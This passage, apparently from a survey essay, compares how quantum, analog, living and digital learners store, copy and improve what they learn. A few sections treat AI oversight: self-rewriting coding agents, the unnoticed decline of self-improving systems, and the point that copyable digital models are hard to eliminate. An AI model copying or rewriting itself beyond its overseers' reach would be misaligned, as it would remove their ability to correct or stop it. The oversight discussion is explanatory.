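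The advantage can grow without limit when an agent tracks something continuous. In one of Thompson and colleagues' examples, an agent imitates a particle drifting around a ring. The agent reports the particle's position at each step, and one of its two inputs makes the particle first jump to the opposite side. If the agent divides the ring into *N* segments, a classical memory holds log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits. Neighbouring positions have nearly the same future, so their quantum states nearly coincide, and the information in the quantum memory stays below a fixed limit no matter how many segments there are. For a typical step of 1% of the circumference, their formula gives a limit of about 5.5 bits. With a million segments, the classical memory holds 20 bits, so the quantum agent saves at least 14.5 *kT* ln 2 of energy per step.

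The saving grows without limit, but only by *kT* ln 2 each time the number of segments doubles. For the saving to equal the energy used by a single operation on a graphics processor, the ring would need about 2<sup>350,000,000</sup> segments.

In the other example, a clock ticks at random intervals and must tick immediately when it receives a reset signal. As the signals come closer together, the heat a classical agent releases per second rises without limit, though again only logarithmically, while a quantum agent with two qubits of memory releases a bounded amount.

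### When the harder strategy becomes the easier one

Quantum memory can also change which of two strategies needs more memory. Kechrimparis and colleagues compare two agents that imitate particle detectors. Alice's detector is perfect but reports each result one step late. Bob's detector reports at once but misses some particles and is blind for one step after each detection.

Suppose a particle arrives in 80% of steps and Bob's detector misses half of those it could catch. Alice has to remember whether a particle came, which takes 0.72 bits on average. Bob has to remember whether the detector has just fired, which takes 0.86 bits classically, so his strategy seems the more complex. With quantum memory, Alice still needs 0.72 bits, because the next output reveals which state the memory was in, so the two states must be perfectly distinct. Bob's states can overlap, because he can report "no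 particle" from either. He therefore needs only 0.52 bits, which makes Alice's strategy the more complex one.

Kechrimparis and colleagues expect such reversals to be common. They also prove a lower limit on memory that holds for every agent, whatever its physics. The memory must hold at least as much information as the agent's past inputs and outputs give about its future outputs, once the future inputs are known. Better hardware can therefore reduce only the memory an agent uses above this limit.

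The comparison uses averages, however. Each detector has two causal states, so its memory fits in one ordinary bit or one qubit. The difference between 0.52 and 0.86 bits saves hardware only if an engineer compresses the memories of many agents together.

The same problem affects larger agents, since a quantum memory can hold little information and still need many qubits. In *Dimension Reduction for Quantum Adaptive Agents*, Sundar and Elliott (2026) address it using the example of a clock with 256 possible ages, which is equally likely to tick at any age and can be reset by an outside signal. The exact quantum version needs eight qubits, as many as the classical version needs bits, but its states rarely use most of that space. They drive the agent with typical inputs, keep only the part of the space that its memory uses most, and correct the update rule so that the probabilities still add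 up to 1.

The smaller clock needs only two qubits but is no longer exact. The error in the table measures how quickly its behaviour becomes distinguishable from the original's.

| Reduced clock | Size of memory | Error per clock lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum | 4 dimensions (2 qubits) | 0.033 |
| Classical, neighbouring ages merged | 4 states (2 bits) | 0.084 |
| Classical, best found by search | 4 states (2 bits) | 0.056 |

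The best classical clock that Sundar and Elliott found needed 11 states, or four bits, to match the quantum one. Their search does not rule out a smaller classical clock. Two qubits therefore replace four bits in a simulation that ignores the equipment needed to protect the qubits from errors. In a small exploratory test of an agent that walks around a ring, a classical model beat the quantum one after the researchers fitted the classical model to the behaviour. They had not fitted the quantum model in the same way, so it might also improve.

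### Experiments with learning agents

Laboratory work on quantum memory has mostly involved processes without inputs. In 2023 Kang-Da Wu and colleagues used photons to imitate a random process with one qubit of memory, more accurately than any classical model could with one bit. Thompson and colleagues say a natural next step is to build an agent that responds to inputs.

Experiments on learning have tested a different advantage, speed. *Speeding-up the decision making of a learning agent* (2017) reports an experiment in which an agent used a trapped-ion processor to choose its actions. The agent searches its memory for an action marked as promising. If 1% of the actions are promising, a classical search takes about 100 tries and a quantum one about 10. The agent decides sooner, but it does not learn from fewer experiences. The paper notes that putting quantum technology inside an agent cannot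 in general reduce how many times it needs to interact with its environment.

Reducing that number requires an environment that is also quantum. Valeria Saggio and colleagues built one for *Experimental quantum speed-up in reinforcement learning agents* (2021), in which the agent and environment exchanged single photons on a programmable optical chip. The agent alternated between two kinds of episode.

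1. In a quantum episode, the agent sends the environment a superposition of possible actions.
2. The environment reverses the sign of the amplitudes of the winning actions.
3. The agent makes the amplitudes interfere, which strengthens the winning actions, and measures the photon to obtain one action.
4. A quantum episode gives no reward, so the agent tries this action in an ordinary episode. If it wins, the agent becomes more likely to choose it again.

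If the chance of winning in an ordinary episode is sin<sup>2</sup> ξ, the quantum step raises it to sin<sup>2</sup> 3ξ, so a 1% chance becomes about 8.8%. The step takes two episodes, so this averages 4.4% per episode, still more than four times the classical chance. *Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Technology* (2026) explains that the researchers corrected for the extra episode by spreading each reward over both kinds of episode. Even then, the quantum agent reached a set winning probability in fewer episodes on average. The benefit disappears when the ordinary chance reaches about 40%, and *Entanglement-Based Quantum Information Technology* (2023) reports that the agent changed to the classical strategy once it had passed the best point to switch.

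For larger problems, the number of trials could fall to roughly its square root, for example from 10,000 to 100. But the environment has to respond to a superposition of actions without disturbing it. A laboratory chip can do this, and so might another quantum device that the agent is learning to control, but in a kitchen or on a road, decoherence would destroy the superposition.

### Why a wholly quantum agent cannot copy its model

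All these agents depend on classical equipment to set them up and read their results. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, ask whether an agent could do without it. They set three conditions for agency:

1. The agent can build a model of its world.
2. It can use the model to compare the likely consequences of different actions.
3. It can reliably carry out the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

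Suppose someone is deciding whether to walk to work or take the bus. Exercise is worth 5 points, getting wet costs 10, and the chance of rain is 80%. The expected utility of walking is 0.8 × (5 − 10) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, so the person should take the bus if its expected utility is higher than that. Calculating the expected utility of each option uses the same information about the weather and the timetable. Adlam and colleagues regard this reuse as copying, which is so easy in a classical system that people overlook it.

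They define a purely quantum system as one that evolves coherently, without measurement or decoherence. In everyday surroundings, decoherence constantly pushes objects into one basis, roughly that of definite positions. A purely quantum agent in a purely quantum environment has no such preferred basis. The states it encounters could be any superpositions, and by the no-cloning theorem, no process can copy them all.

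The proof is short. Suppose a machine copies the states 0 and 1, so that 0 becomes 00 and 1 becomes 11. Quantum evolution is linear, which means that the machine acts on each part of a superposition separately. From *a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩ it therefore produces

*a*|00⟩ + *b*|11⟩.

Two true copies would be

(*a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩)(*a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩) = *a*<sup>2</sup>|00⟩ + *ab*|01⟩ + *ab*|10⟩ + *b*<sup>2</sup>|11⟩.

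The two results agree only if *a* or *b* is zero. With amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8, for instance, the machine gives 01 an amplitude of 0, while true copies would give it 0.48. A machine that copies 0 and 1 therefore fails on every superposition of them. The theorem allows perfect copying when the state is known to belong to a particular basis, as it always is in an ordinary computer.

The agent could instead move a state from the environment into its memory. But the environment would no longer contain that state, so a model of it would not help the agent decide what to do next.

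### Why it cannot reliably pick the best action

Adlam and colleagues then remove the copying problem by imagining an environment full of identical copies of one unknown state. The agent's goal is to turn one copy into the state 0, and it has two possible actions. It tries each action on a separate copy, then applies the more successful one to a third copy. The agent may not make any measurements, so the results of the trials have to control the final action directly.

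This works if one trial gives exactly 0 and the other exactly 1. Otherwise the verdict is a superposition and, by linearity, the agent applies a mixture of actions. In one example, the state has a 75% chance of giving 0 when measured. The agent can either leave it alone, which is clearly better, or swap 0 and 1.

| Result of the two trials | Weight | What the agent does | Chance of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
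| Only leaving alone worked | 9/16 | leaves it alone | 75% |
| Only swapping worked | 1/16 | swaps | 25% |
| Both worked, or neither did | 6/16 | combines the two | 50% |

The overall chance is 62.5%, so the agent does worse after deliberating than if it had left the state alone. Adlam and colleagues prove that no coherent operation can pick the better action for every state.

This proof rules out perfect selection, but the agent in it tries each action only once. With unlimited copies, it could try each action ten times and let a coherent circuit count the successes. In the example, the circuit would give the better action a weight of about 99%, and more copies would bring that closer to 100%. The agent would fail only when two actions were almost equally good, when the choice hardly matters. Adlam and colleagues could reply that a count spread over many parts is already a classical feature,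 like the majority vote that makes up a classical bit. That would support their view that agency needs classical resources, but it would make the boundary between quantum and classical agents a matter of degree.

### Imperfect copies and other kinds of agent

Without a supply of identical states, the agent could make imperfect copies. The usual measure of their quality is fidelity, the probability that a copy passes a test for being in the original state. The best machine that works equally well on every qubit state makes *M* copies from one original, each with a fidelity of (2*M* + 1)/(3*M*).

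| Copies made | Fidelity of each |
|---|---|
| 2 | 83% |
| 3 | 78% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 70% |
| No limit | approaches 67% |

A randomly chosen state would score 50% on average, so the copies get worse as the agent has more actions to compare. Adlam and colleagues tested four decision circuits on 26 states. The average fidelity to the desired result was between 66% and 69%, whether the circuits received perfect or imperfect copies. The imperfect copies did as well because their states were linked, or entangled, and the circuits could use these links. In these tests the agent gained nothing by comparing two actions, since a circuit that tried only one did as well. The researchers leave open whether better circuits exist.

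The argument also depends on a demanding definition of agency, which requires an agent to compare alternatives. A thermostat does not do this, and neither does a robot that has learned a fixed response to each situation. Adlam and colleagues accept that a purely quantum system can carry out a single calculation of this kind exactly, but argue that a table with a response for every situation would be impossibly large in a complex world. They cite a 2025 proof by Jonathan Richens and colleagues that any system able to pursue long-term goals in complex environments must in effect contain a model of its world.

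An agent could, however, use a single model without copying it, by simulating one action, recording the evaluation, undoing the simulation and trying the next action. In a coherent system, recording the evaluation disturbs the model unless the evaluation was certain, so this works well only for clear-cut choices. The argument is therefore strong against a quantum agent that weighs uncertain options in an unfamiliar quantum world. It applies much less to simpler kinds of adaptation, and Adlam and colleagues do not focus on learning.

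Their argument also applies to the Penrose–Hameroff proposal that microtubules carry out the brain's deliberation by quantum computation. Microtubules doing this could copy incoming information only if its basis were known. Adlam and colleagues argue that if the basis is known, the quantum computation seems redundant.

### How the two results fit together

The agents that save memory and energy are hybrids, because only the memory between their inputs and outputs is quantum. Their inputs arrive in a known basis, like Bob's two questions, and a measurement turns each output into a definite answer. Elliott and colleagues prove that some strategies also require the agent to discard quantum information into its surroundings at every step.

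These agents do not choose their strategies either. Sundar and Elliott take the strategy as given and look for a smaller memory to carry it out. Any comparison of alternatives happens beforehand, in a designer's mind or on an ordinary computer. A quantum Alice follows the rules of the game without modelling Bob or considering what else to say, so she would not count as an agent under Adlam and colleagues' definition.

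The two groups disagree on one point. Adlam and colleagues claim that a quantum agent that knows the basis of its classical environment is not meaningfully different from a classical agent. A classical Alice with four memory states can give the same answers with the same probabilities, but the quantum Alice needs half the memory and, in the ideal case, releases a third of the heat. Quantum memory therefore still helps an agent that knows the basis, but only by making it more efficient.

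### The no-programming theorem

A learning agent has to change its own strategy, but storing the learned program in quantum memory as well saves no space if the program must work exactly. Michael Nielsen and Isaac Chuang proved this in 1997. Their no-programming theorem concerns a fixed quantum device that receives some data and a program state, which determines the operation the device performs on the data.

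Suppose program P makes the device perform operation U, and program Q makes it perform V. Coherent evolution never changes the overlap between two states, so

overlap of P and Q = (overlap of the used programs) × (overlap of U's output and V's output).

The left side does not depend on the data, but the overlap of the outputs does if U and V are truly different operations. The equation can therefore hold for all data only if both sides are zero, so P and Q must be perfectly distinguishable. For example, if U leaves a qubit unchanged and V swaps 0 and 1, then the data 0 gives the outputs 0 and 1. These have no overlap, so the two programs cannot overlap either.

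Ten qubits can therefore hold at most 1,024 different exact programs, the same number as ten bits. Since a quantum computer has infinitely many possible operations, no device of finite size can store a program for each one. A quantum agent's memory states can overlap without violating the theorem because they only have to give the right probabilities for inputs in a known basis, whereas a program must work on every quantum state it receives.

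A program can take up less space if it is allowed to be approximate or to fail sometimes. In 2010 Alessandro Bisio and colleagues studied a learner that can use an unknown quantum operation a limited number of times and must later imitate it as accurately as possible. They proved that for a broad class of operations the learner loses nothing by measuring its stored state and keeping only a classical description. Quantum storage can still help if the learner needs the exact operation and can accept failures. In 2019 Michal Sedlák and colleagues showed that after *N* uses of an unknown one-qubit operation, a learner can reproduce it exactly with probability *N*/(*N* + 3), which is 25% after one use and 90% after 27. But each attempt uses up the stored state, while the learner can use a classical description to imitate the operation any number of times.

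## Which hardware lets a learner be copied, repaired and rewritten?

An engineer can exactly copy a classical description of a learner, but the no-cloning theorem rules this out for an unknown quantum state. Identical copies can pool what they learn, and a saved copy lets a learner try a risky change and go back if the change fails. Living tissue can't pool learning in this way or return to a saved state, but it can heal and rebuild itself.

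### Immortal and mortal computation

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, calls digital models immortal because exactly the same model can run on different machines. If one machine burns down, an engineer can load the saved weights onto another. Making models portable in this way requires precisely made chips and a lot of energy, since every chip has to do exactly what the program specifies.

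A learner may not need that exactness, because training can adjust it to whatever its hardware does. Hinton therefore suggests letting low-power analog devices learn to use their own peculiarities. The weights then suit only one device, and what that device has learned is lost when it fails, so Hinton calls this computation mortal. Thompson's tone detector is a small example of this dependence on one device, since it did worse on another chip of the same type.

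Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, argue that artificial general intelligence may have to be mortal. They concede that such programs could be brittle, but expect them to save a lot of energy by processing data where it is stored. That saving does not require mortality, because Loihi 2 does the same with digital weights that an engineer can copy exactly. A learner has to be mortal only to get the further savings that come from tolerating differences between devices.

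### How identical copies pool what they learn

Two copies of a digital network can train on different data and combine the results by averaging. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in both. Copy A's examples would raise it by 0.04, and copy B's would lower it by 0.01. Both copies apply the average change, +0.015, and end up with 0.515. If the two sets of examples are the same size, a single network trained on both sets would make the same change, because the slope of an average error is the average of the slopes. The copies remain identical, so the process can continue indefinitely, with thousands of copies at once.

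Averaging the weights of two networks can fail if the networks are not copies of each other. Suppose a network has two hidden units, one that detects vertical edges and one that detects horizontal edges, and subtracts the second signal from the first using outgoing weights of +1 and −1. A network trained separately may have the same detectors in the opposite order, with weights of −1 and +1. Both networks produce the same output, but each outgoing weight averages to zero, so the merged network always outputs zero.

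In 2022 Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues reordered the units of one trained network to match another's, and could then average the weights of some pairs with little loss in performance. Nobody can do this with two brains, because brains differ in their wiring and number of neurons, and there is no way to read or set their synapses.

Learners that differ have to teach by example, which machine-learning researchers call distillation. The teacher answers many questions, and the student adjusts its own weights until its answers match, though its weights may end up completely different from the teacher's. A digital teacher can also give the probability it assigns to each possible answer. For a photograph it might report 90% dog, 9% wolf and 1% cat, from which the student also learns that this dog looks a little like a wolf. Hinton expects analog computers to pass on knowledge this way, and calls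 education "a slow and painful process".

### A weight update against a sentence

In an interview with Tom Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning*, Hinton estimated that copies of a model with a trillion weights exchange about a trillion bits each time they share changes to their weights. A spoken sentence carries perhaps 100 bits, and people convey about ten bits a second at best. The table assumes 20-word sentences and a data-centre link that carries 400 billion bits a second.

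| Message | Bits | Time to say it aloud | Time over the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 100 | 10 seconds | 0.25 nanoseconds |
| A book of 100,000 words | 500,000 | 14 hours | 1.25 microseconds |
| A weight update | 1 trillion | about 3,200 years | 2.5 seconds |

The update is as large as ten billion sentences, which fits Hinton's remark that digital models are "billions of times" better at sharing. Hinton says only "millions" in the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*. Part of the advantage comes from transmission speed rather than sharing weights, since a computer can also send a whole book in about a microsecond.

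The copies also learn less from one another than the size of the update suggests. A copy's update depends only on its starting weights, which all the copies already have, and on the data it studied, so it cannot carry more new information than those data. If each copy studied a million words between exchanges, the words would contain about 5 million bits at Hinton's rate, and sending them would be much faster than sending the update. The update is useful because it saves the other copies the work of studying the words.

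Hinton expects sharing what has been learned to become more important for AI agents that act in the real world, where they cannot gain experience faster than events happen. A thousand identical robots that each practise for an hour could pool about 42 days of experience. Fifteen neural cultures can combine their answers by voting but cannot merge what they have learned.

### Whether analog learners have to be mortal

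An analog learner is mortal only if nobody can measure and reproduce its settings well enough. In a crossbar, these settings are conductances, which engineers can read one row at a time and write onto a second array, much as they already load computer-trained weights onto memristors.

If devices respond differently to the same setting, engineers can record each device's response and correct for it. Operators of BrainScaleS-2 chips calibrate them this way so that neurons on different chips behave alike. The match need not be perfect, since Pandey and colleagues' simulated transistor network tolerated large mismatches once it had learned.

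Calibrated devices could share weight changes much as digital copies do, but each exchange would take time and energy, and repeated writing wears out memristors. Calibration also corrects for the differences between devices that a mortal learner, whose knowledge is tied to one device, would exploit. Builders of analog hardware can choose how closely to tie a learner to its device, but builders of neural cultures currently cannot.

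### Programs that rewrite themselves

A digital system can change its own code and check the result before relying on it. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an extreme version, the Gödel machine. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits it as the first concept of a problem-solver that refers to and rewrites all of itself.

1. The machine starts with a program for its task and another that searches for proofs.
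2. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and the utility it should maximise.
3. The proof searcher looks for a proof that making a particular change to the code now would give higher expected utility than continuing to search.
4. If it finds a proof, the machine makes the change, which may include rewriting the proof searcher.

The third step already accounts for the chance of finding a better change later, so the machine gains nothing by waiting once it has a proof. But such proofs are impossible in practice for realistic systems. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. Even a change that seems sure to help, such as adding a testing tool that suits one setup, may confuse the agent in another.

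Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced proof with testing. Their system began with one simple agent that could run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent read the logs of its test results, proposed an improvement and wrote it into a new version of its own code. The system tested the new agent on programming problems and added it to the archive if it could still edit code. Agents that scored worse than their parents were kept because they might lead to better ones several generations later.

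The best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which tests real problems in Python software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Versions of the system without self-improvement or without the archive did worse. All the gains came from changes to the code around the language model, such as better editing tools and ways of managing long inputs. The model's weights and the rules for choosing parents stayed fixed.

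The starting agent was deliberately basic, which left a lot of room for improvement. Anthropic, which made the language model used for SWE-bench, had reported 49% in 2024 with hand-written code around the same model. The system had therefore, by itself, roughly matched what skilled engineers had already achieved.

Humans had also written the step that turned test results into instructions for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this step editable as well. The earlier system did not need this because its tests were coding tasks and so was rewriting its own code, which meant that an agent that got better at the tests also got better at changing itself. An agent that got better at writing poetry might not get better at changing itself.

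The new system improved about as much on Polyglot as the first, although it was not designed specifically for coding. It did significantly better than earlier self-improving systems at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots. It also gave itself a persistent memory and a way to track its performance. When the researchers applied the improvement procedure it had developed to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, the procedure still produced better agents. The language models' weights and the evaluation methods stayed fixed throughout. The researchers say their results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

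*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two related designs. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by measuring how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while it works. Other systems do change a model's weights, by training it on data it has generated.

One difficulty in making such systems more open-ended, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is keeping the process improving rather than degenerating. Saved versions help because people can go back to one from before the decline. But people have to notice the decline first, and they may miss it if their benchmarks don't measure the faults involved.

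### Memories in rebuilt brains

Living tissue changes its structure without saving earlier versions. If a flatworm is cut in two, each half can regrow the rest of the body, and the tail half can grow a new brain. If a memory survived in the tail half, it would mean tissue can restore what the animal learned even after losing the brain.

In 1955 James McConnell and Robert Thompson reported that flatworms could learn to react to a light that came before an electric shock. McConnell later reported that worms still remembered this after regrowing their heads. In 2013 Tal Shomrat and Michael Levin used automated equipment to test a different kind of memory. Worms that had fed in a rough-floored dish later began feeding there sooner than other worms. According to *Evolution of memory system‐related genes*, the worms remembered a familiar environment for at least 14 days, which is long enough to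 regrow a head. Worms with regrown heads showed the effect only after a short reminder session. *Vertically- and horizontally-transmitted memories*, a review that Levin co-wrote, calls these experiments properly controlled, but says nobody yet understands how the information reaches the new brain.

In *Retention and Distribution of Dopamine-Dependent Reward Memory in Regenerating Planaria*, Samuel, Hakes and colleagues (2026) trained 15 flatworms by giving them sugar solution on a smooth surface, which flatworms normally like less than a rough one. Untrained worms spent 43% of a half-hour test on the smooth side, and trained worms spent 66%. The researchers then cut the trained worms in two, and 27 of the 30 halves moved to the smooth side, compared with four of 20 halves from untrained worms. Familiarity with the smooth surface does not explain the result, because when 15 other worms received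 a drug that blocks dopamine signals during the same training, 14 still preferred the rough side.

But this test came soon after the cut, before any brain could regrow. A flatworm's nerve cords run the length of its body, so the tail halves still contained neurons that were present during training. The evidence for memory in regrown worms is weaker, because that test used only six worms trained with sugar alone.

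The original experiments now look doubtful. Kelso, Snyder and Gershman (2026) repeated a well-controlled version of the light-and-shock training in *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* and found no learning. Reactions to the light changed by an average of −0.02 per session, compared with +1.40 in the 1967 study they were copying. A computer analysis of the worms' shapes in a more modern version of the training also found no learning. The team did not test memory after regeneration or learning about food, so these results do not contradict the later studies. They do weaken McConnell's claim that worms remembered the training after regrowing their heads, because it depends on the worms having learned in the first place.

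Insects also rebuild much of their brains during metamorphosis. Blackiston, Casey and Weiss (2008), in *Retention of Memory through Metamorphosis*, paired a smell with electric shocks for caterpillars of the moth *Manduca sexta*, and the adult moths still avoided the smell. Washing the trained insects' pupae did not remove the aversion, and applying the smell to untrained pupae did not produce it, so traces of the chemical were not the cause. Caterpillars trained at an earlier stage did not avoid the smell as adults. The researchers suggest that the memory lasts only if the connections that store it survive the rebuilding. If so, the moth keeps the memory in a part of its brain that stays intact rather than restoring it from elsewhere.

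The result may not hold for all insects. *No evidence for aversive associative olfactory memory through metamorphosis in Drosophila* found no such memory in fruit flies, though the experiment could not distinguish a lost memory from one the adults failed to retrieve.

### Repair without a backup

A neural culture cannot regrow itself as a flatworm can, and it does not last long. Cortical Labs says its CL1 units keep neurons alive for up to six months. In 2024 the Swiss company FinalSpark reported that organoids on its electrodes lasted up to 100 days. When a culture dies, experimenters have to grow and train another, which will be wired differently. Replacing a DishBrain culture this way would have lost little, since the cultures seemed to start learning from scratch in each session.

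Some electronic networks can recover from damage. After Dillavou and colleagues cut connections in their 2021 resistor network, it could learn its task again, because each remaining resistor adjusts itself and there is no central processor to fail. Someone has to supply the training examples again, because the network relearns the task rather than recovering a stored memory. A digital network can also retrain after losing some of its units, but loading the saved weights onto a working machine is usually easier.

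### Whether growth is a different kind of change

Software can represent the growth of new parts as well as changes to stored numbers. A program can store a network as a list of units and connections, and add entries when a rule calls for growth. In 2002 Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published a method that starts with very simple networks and adds units and connections by mutation.

A network can grow without forgetting anything. For example, a programmer can replace a hidden unit that has an outgoing weight of 0.8 with two copies that each have an outgoing weight of 0.4. The network's output stays the same. If the programmer then makes the copies slightly different, further training can give them different roles.

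In *Self-Improvising Memory*, Levin describes the harder problem of adapting a memory to a new body. A caterpillar crawls and eats leaves, but the butterfly it becomes flies and drinks nectar, so a memory of which muscles to move when food is near would be useless to the adult unless the brain reinterpreted it. Engineers face a similar problem when they transfer a skill between robots with different joints. Blackiston and colleagues' experiment does not show that insects can translate a skill from one body to another, because the moths only had to avoid a smell. If insects can do this, and the translation follows rules that people could discover, a program could follow those rules too.

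Tissue differs from software in two other ways. A flatworm makes new neurons from food, while a growing program can only fill memory that someone has already manufactured. This is Rosen's point that a program does not build the machine it runs on. Tissue also has to make every change to its only copy, so an animal whose brain rewires badly has no earlier version to return to, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine could discard a version that no longer worked.

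### Inspecting and correcting a learner

These differences affect how people could oversee an AI system on each kind of hardware. Engineers can test a digital model repeatedly from exactly the same state and restore an earlier version if training goes wrong. Belrose (2026), in *AIs are not people*, an essay mainly about consciousness, contrasts this with organisms, which have "no pause button" and no backup. Zhang and colleagues used some of the advantages of digital hardware in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, where they isolated the agents from other systems and kept a traceable record of changes to the code.

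Inspectors could not examine most of what a neural culture had learned, so they would have to judge it mainly by its behaviour, and each test might change the tissue. An analog device that nobody can read accurately would present a similar problem, though its operators could switch learning off during a test. Inspectors can read every weight in a digital model, but nobody can work out from a trillion numbers everything the model will do.

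A digital system is also harder to eliminate because it is easy to copy. Hinton points out in his abstract for the University of Bristol lecture that a digital model can survive the total destruction of its hardware if its weights are stored somewhere. Destroying the only device that holds a mortal learner destroys what the learner has learned, unless it has already taught another learner.

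## When living learners do better, is the cause the hardware or the algorithm?

Brains seem to learn from less data than digital systems, to go on learning for decades, and to use very little energy. Any of these advantages could come from the brain's material or from the way it learns. One test is to try different learning algorithms on an ordinary processor. If the processor then matches the living learner, the advantage did not depend on living tissue. Failure is less informative, because programmers may not have found the right algorithm yet.

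### The words a child hears

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). A token is a word or part of a word, so 33 trillion tokens is roughly 25 trillion words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) estimates that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12. The model was therefore trained on between 300,000 and a million words for every word a 12-year-old has heard.

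Part of the gap exists because builders wanted their models to know more than a child does. No 12-year-old knows organic chemistry, dozens of languages and several kinds of computer code. Children also learn from more than words. A human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, according to a 2006 estimate scaled up from guinea pigs. At that rate, a child's two eyes would have sent about 10<sup>15</sup> bits by age four, roughly the size of 33 trillion tokens stored as plain text. But much of what the eyes send is repetitive, and children born blind also learn to talk without hearing trillions of words.

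Evolution gives children a head start too. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, so its contribution must be fairly compact. If that contribution is a good starting structure and a good learning rule, programmers could in principle copy both without using cells.

In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, entrants train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The current rules also limit training to ten passes over the text. One of the contest's tests, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model is right when it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares scores from several years.

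| Learner | Words of experience | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 75% |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| Individual adults | about 50 million by age five | about 90% |

GPT-BERT, which learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones, did better than GPT-2 after training on a tenth as many words. Some of the gain may come from its training texts, which included material written by a larger model. The small models do much worse on rarer constructions. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of these, and did barely better than chance at forming questions.

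Language models trained on 100 million words or fewer do worse on meaning than on grammar. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that some entries matched a Llama model with 70 billion weights on BLiMP, a grammar test, but all fell short of people on tests of language understanding. An autonomous AI research system developed the entry that led the 10-million-word contest on 8 September 2026, which Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*. The leading entries in that contest scored between 36% and 41% on everyday physical knowledge, where guessing gives 37.5%. In the 100-million-word contest, the best score on elementary world knowledge was 59.5%, where guessing gives 50%, according to *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026). *Baby Scale* (2026) found a similar pattern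 in models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard.

Children also get better at learning words as they grow. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) analysed parents' reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, and modelled the odds that a child says a given word as a power of the child's age. The estimated exponents for children were between 10.6 and 13.3. With an exponent of 11, a 10% increase in age nearly triples the odds, while with an exponent of 1 it raises them by 10%. Language models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children had exponents of about 1. The measurements differ somewhat, because a child has to say a word and the models only had to predict it.

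Frank suggests that children's memory and processing speed improve, and that they use the language they know to work out new words. Large language models can also learn words this way, since they can use an invented word correctly after reading one definition. But Charpentier and colleagues note that the circuits for this kind of learning appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. No digital system has yet learned language as well as a child from as few words, and nobody knows whether doing so requires more than a better algorithm.

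### Learning a game in two hours

Games allow a closer match, because a person and a program can play for the same length of time. On the Atari 100k benchmark, an agent gets about two hours of play in each of 26 video games. *JEDI* (2026) gives the usual score as

(agent − random play) / (human − random play),

so if random play earns 10 points, a person 110 and the agent 200, the agent scores 190%. The human players had similarly limited practice.

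In 2021 an agent called EfficientZero became the first to beat the human scores on average with limited data. It learned to predict the results of its actions and used those predictions to look ahead. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) reports a mean score of 190% and a median of 116%, where 100% is the human score, although EfficientZero beat the human score in only 14 of the 26 games. A deep Q-network had needed 500 times as much data to reach a mean of 220% and a median of 96%.

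Later agents mostly practise inside a learned simulation of the game. In 2025 Maxime Burchi and Radu Timofte's TWISTER averaged 162% without looking ahead before each move. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports 110% for a single model that plays all 26 games. In *From Observations to Events*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) also trained strong agents to predict when something in the scene would change, which improved their performance by 10% to 45% on Atari and other benchmarks.

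People come to these games already knowing about ladders, keys and enemies, while the agents start from random weights. On this measure, digital learners need no more data than people do. They make up for the short playing time with computation. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reports training times of 4 to 150 hours per game on one graphics card, depending on the agent.

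ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark launched in March 2026, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games with no stated rules or goal. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a score of 100% means finishing every level in no more actions than people playing for the first time. The best AI model scored 0.5% in March and 7.8% in July. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% by December with a special test setup.

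Some of the gains came from software around the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes settings that let GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6's score on the public games rose from 13% to 95% with no change to its weights. A digital learner can therefore learn a new game from very little experience after enough preparation, though that preparation included far more text than any person could read.

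### Networks that stop being able to learn

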